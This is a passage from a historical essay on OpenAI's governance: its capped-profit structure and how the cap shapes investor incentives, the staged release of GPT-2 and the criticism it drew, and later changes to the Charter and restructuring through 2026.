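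Bostrom had also favoured openness about safety techniques. But publishing less about everything else makes the promise to stop harder to keep. If the two labs in the example delayed publication by a year instead of six months, a lab ten months behind would think it was two months ahead.

### The capped-profit company

Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that there was an appetite for donations to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investments. Zilis reported that by 25 March Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. In April she described the scheme as shares with a fixed maximum return.

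OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI needed to spend billions of dollars on computing, supercomputers and staff. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and later investors would probably have a lower limit. Any returns above the limits belonged to the original non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

The board had eight members, including Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. Only a minority could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation and pay investors little or nothing. These terms made the stop-and-assist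 clause more credible, because an ordinary company's shareholders might sue if it gave up a race it could win.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about AGI's potential to cause "rapid change". It gave three ways this could happen: machines might pursue goals their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people might subvert AI systems, or an out-of-control economy might grow without improving people's lives. This is the closest OpenAI came in these documents to a public warning about takeoff, but it didn't say whether "rapid" meant days or decades, or whether AI would improve itself.

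#### What the cap does

TechCrunch gave a simple example on the day of the announcement. An investor who puts in $10 million reaches the cap after receiving $1 billion. If that $10 million buys a right to 1% of whatever the company pays out, the results are:

| Total paid out | Investor's 1% without a cap | Investor's 1% with the cap | Extra money for the non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
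| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap matters if one company suddenly captures a large part of the world economy, as it might after a fast takeoff, but it makes no difference to lesser successes, even very large ones. A limit agreed in advance requires no new law. Governments could tax such wealth without one, but they would need time to pass the laws, and the owners might already be too powerful to tax.

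The cap can also change how much risk investors want a company to take. Suppose a cautious launch of an AGI is certain to return 100 times their money, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 1,000 times or nothing. Without a cap, investors should prefer the reckless launch, which returns 500 times their money on average. A cap of 100 times lowers that average to 50, so they should prefer the cautious launch. OpenAI later gave this kind of reason for the cap, saying that it didn't want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

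The cap gives no incentive for caution when all the possible returns are below it. If a cautious launch returns 5 times the investment and a reckless one has an even chance of returning 50 times or nothing, the reckless launch returns 25 times on average, with or without a cap of 100 times. A lab under pressure from competitors, years before it makes a large profit, is in that position. The cap is therefore much better at restraining greed when a lab is close to AGI than at keeping it from rushing in earlier years.

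Capping profits also does nothing to spread control. In the $10 trillion case, nearly all the money above the caps would go to one non-profit, whose directors would decide how humanity benefited. That is better than leaving it to investors, since the directors had a legal duty to the mission. But the public couldn't vote them out, and the founders' worry about a few people holding too much power would apply to them too. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it, which was a real check on investors but gave the board even more power.

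Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the 100x cap on investors' returns wouldn't become 1,000x, since OpenAI had already changed its structure once. He noticed that people who thought the company made sense mostly gave AGI a serious chance, roughly 5% or more, of arriving soon. Someone who expects AGI sees the cap as making backers give up most of a fortune, but without that expectation, OpenAI looks like a start-up that lets them multiply their money by 100.

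The company soon found a way to earn money before AGI. On 6 March Altman sent Musk his draft of the announcement, which described OpenAI as open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", but OpenAI removed that phrase before publication. In July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, which would become its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that the licences would pay for its work on AGI.

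### GPT-2

OpenAI first applied the Charter's line on publishing to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described the model in *Better language models and their implications* and announced that it would withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

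OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails in bulk. It quoted the Charter and said GPT-2 might be an early case of the concerns it had expected. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right. In May it adopted what it called staged release, putting out larger versions every few months so that people could study each one before the next:

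| Release, 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

#### What OpenAI found

In August OpenAI reported a study by researchers at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-size model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model. The small increase between the half-size and full models made OpenAI more willing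 to release the full one.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But if a website received a million posts, 1% of them by GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written.

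By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the worry was exaggerated, that caution had worked, or that misuse had gone undetected. The first explanation seems best, because some groups already had access to larger models and fraudsters had cheaper methods.

#### The researchers' objections

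Some researchers criticized the decision. Sam Bowman of New York University called it a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed other researchers without a real long-term benefit to safety, as quoted in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought the risks were still far away, according to the same article. She told VentureBeat that the decision would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

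Others objected to the publicity. OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to a few journalists first, and some of them wrote about a robot apocalypse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted better public education instead of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats" (EFF).

The critics were largely right about copying. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy as a recent graduate, argued that withholding the original mainly delayed work on detecting fake text, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. OpenAI had expected some copying but hoped to limit who did it first and give people more time to prepare. Several other groups did hold back their largest models.

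One of the better defences of withholding the full GPT-2 model was about how researchers should handle later models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research would be sustainable only if researchers considered a model's effects before releasing it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work. He said OpenAI was creating some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

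Clark's argument is reasonable, but a practice run does harm if people conclude from it that the danger was never real. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing the decision to that of a trader who is right about the future but wrong about the timing. By 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

#### Whether takeoff played a part

There is little sign that fear of a fast takeoff influenced the decision. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI or self-improvement. People could have used GPT-2 for spam regardless of how fast AI improved afterwards.

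In 2016, Sutskever had proposed holding back the science. With GPT-2, OpenAI instead published most of the science and withheld the finished model. That could slow a spammer who couldn't afford to train one, but a well-equipped rival could follow the paper to train its own.

Staged release depends on a slow takeoff. GPT-2's took nine months, during which researchers ran surveys, built detectors and wrote reports. If AI doubled in ability every week, it would double 39 times in nine months, and studying the first version would teach researchers very little about the last. Clark's precedents might help people decide whom to consult and what to test before a sudden takeoff begins, but they couldn't run the same process during one.

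### Safety, competition or money

OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, but it also had competitive reasons. In January 2018 Karpathy had warned Musk that open research mostly helped Google, and in the Charter OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. It also needed capital, and investors are unlikely to pay billions for technology that anyone can download.

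These motives would lead a lab to keep different things secret. A lab worried about misuse would withhold whatever makes harm easier, and release it once the danger proved small. A lab worried about rivals would hide its methods. A lab that needs revenue would withhold whatever customers will pay for, even after it proved harmless.

The decision to withhold GPT-2 fits the safety explanation best. It did little to keep Google behind, because OpenAI published its main method. The publicity may have helped OpenAI recruit and raise money, but if money was the main reason for withholding the model, it is hard to explain why OpenAI released it in full in November, four months after the Microsoft deal. The release is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because by then larger models existed and GPT-2 had little commercial value left to protect.

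The need for money explains more of what followed. In 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and sold other customers access to the model without releasing it. This also let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the model, so it now had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the model closed. The commercial reason applied whether or not the safety argument for secrecy held in a particular case. Sutskever had accepted that argument when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so the need for money didn't create it.

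All three motives came from the belief that AGI would take enormous amounts of computing power. That belief led OpenAI to seek investors, and it implied that a hardware lead would be valuable and that only a few organisations could produce a powerful trained model.

### What remains in 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman published a new set of principles that left out the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, though OpenAI kept the Charter, including the clause, on its website. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The change came as the clause was becoming relevant, since Legg had guessed in December 2025 that a minimal AGI was about two years away. Earlier in April 2026, Altman had written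 on his blog that AGI had a "ring of power" quality and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring, an image Musk had once used against DeepMind.

By 2023 OpenAI had changed its rules to let the profit cap rise, much as Irpan had feared, and the cap ended in October 2025 when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation whose investors can earn unlimited returns. Fortune (2025) reported that the change would let it raise even more capital. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the company but owned 26% of it after the restructuring. It would receive about a quarter of a $10 trillion payout, whereas the 2019 structure would have given it everything above the investors' and employees' caps. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

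Altman now calls the worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to release AI in steps and learn from each one. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first language models since GPT-2 that anyone can download and run, but it keeps its strongest models closed.
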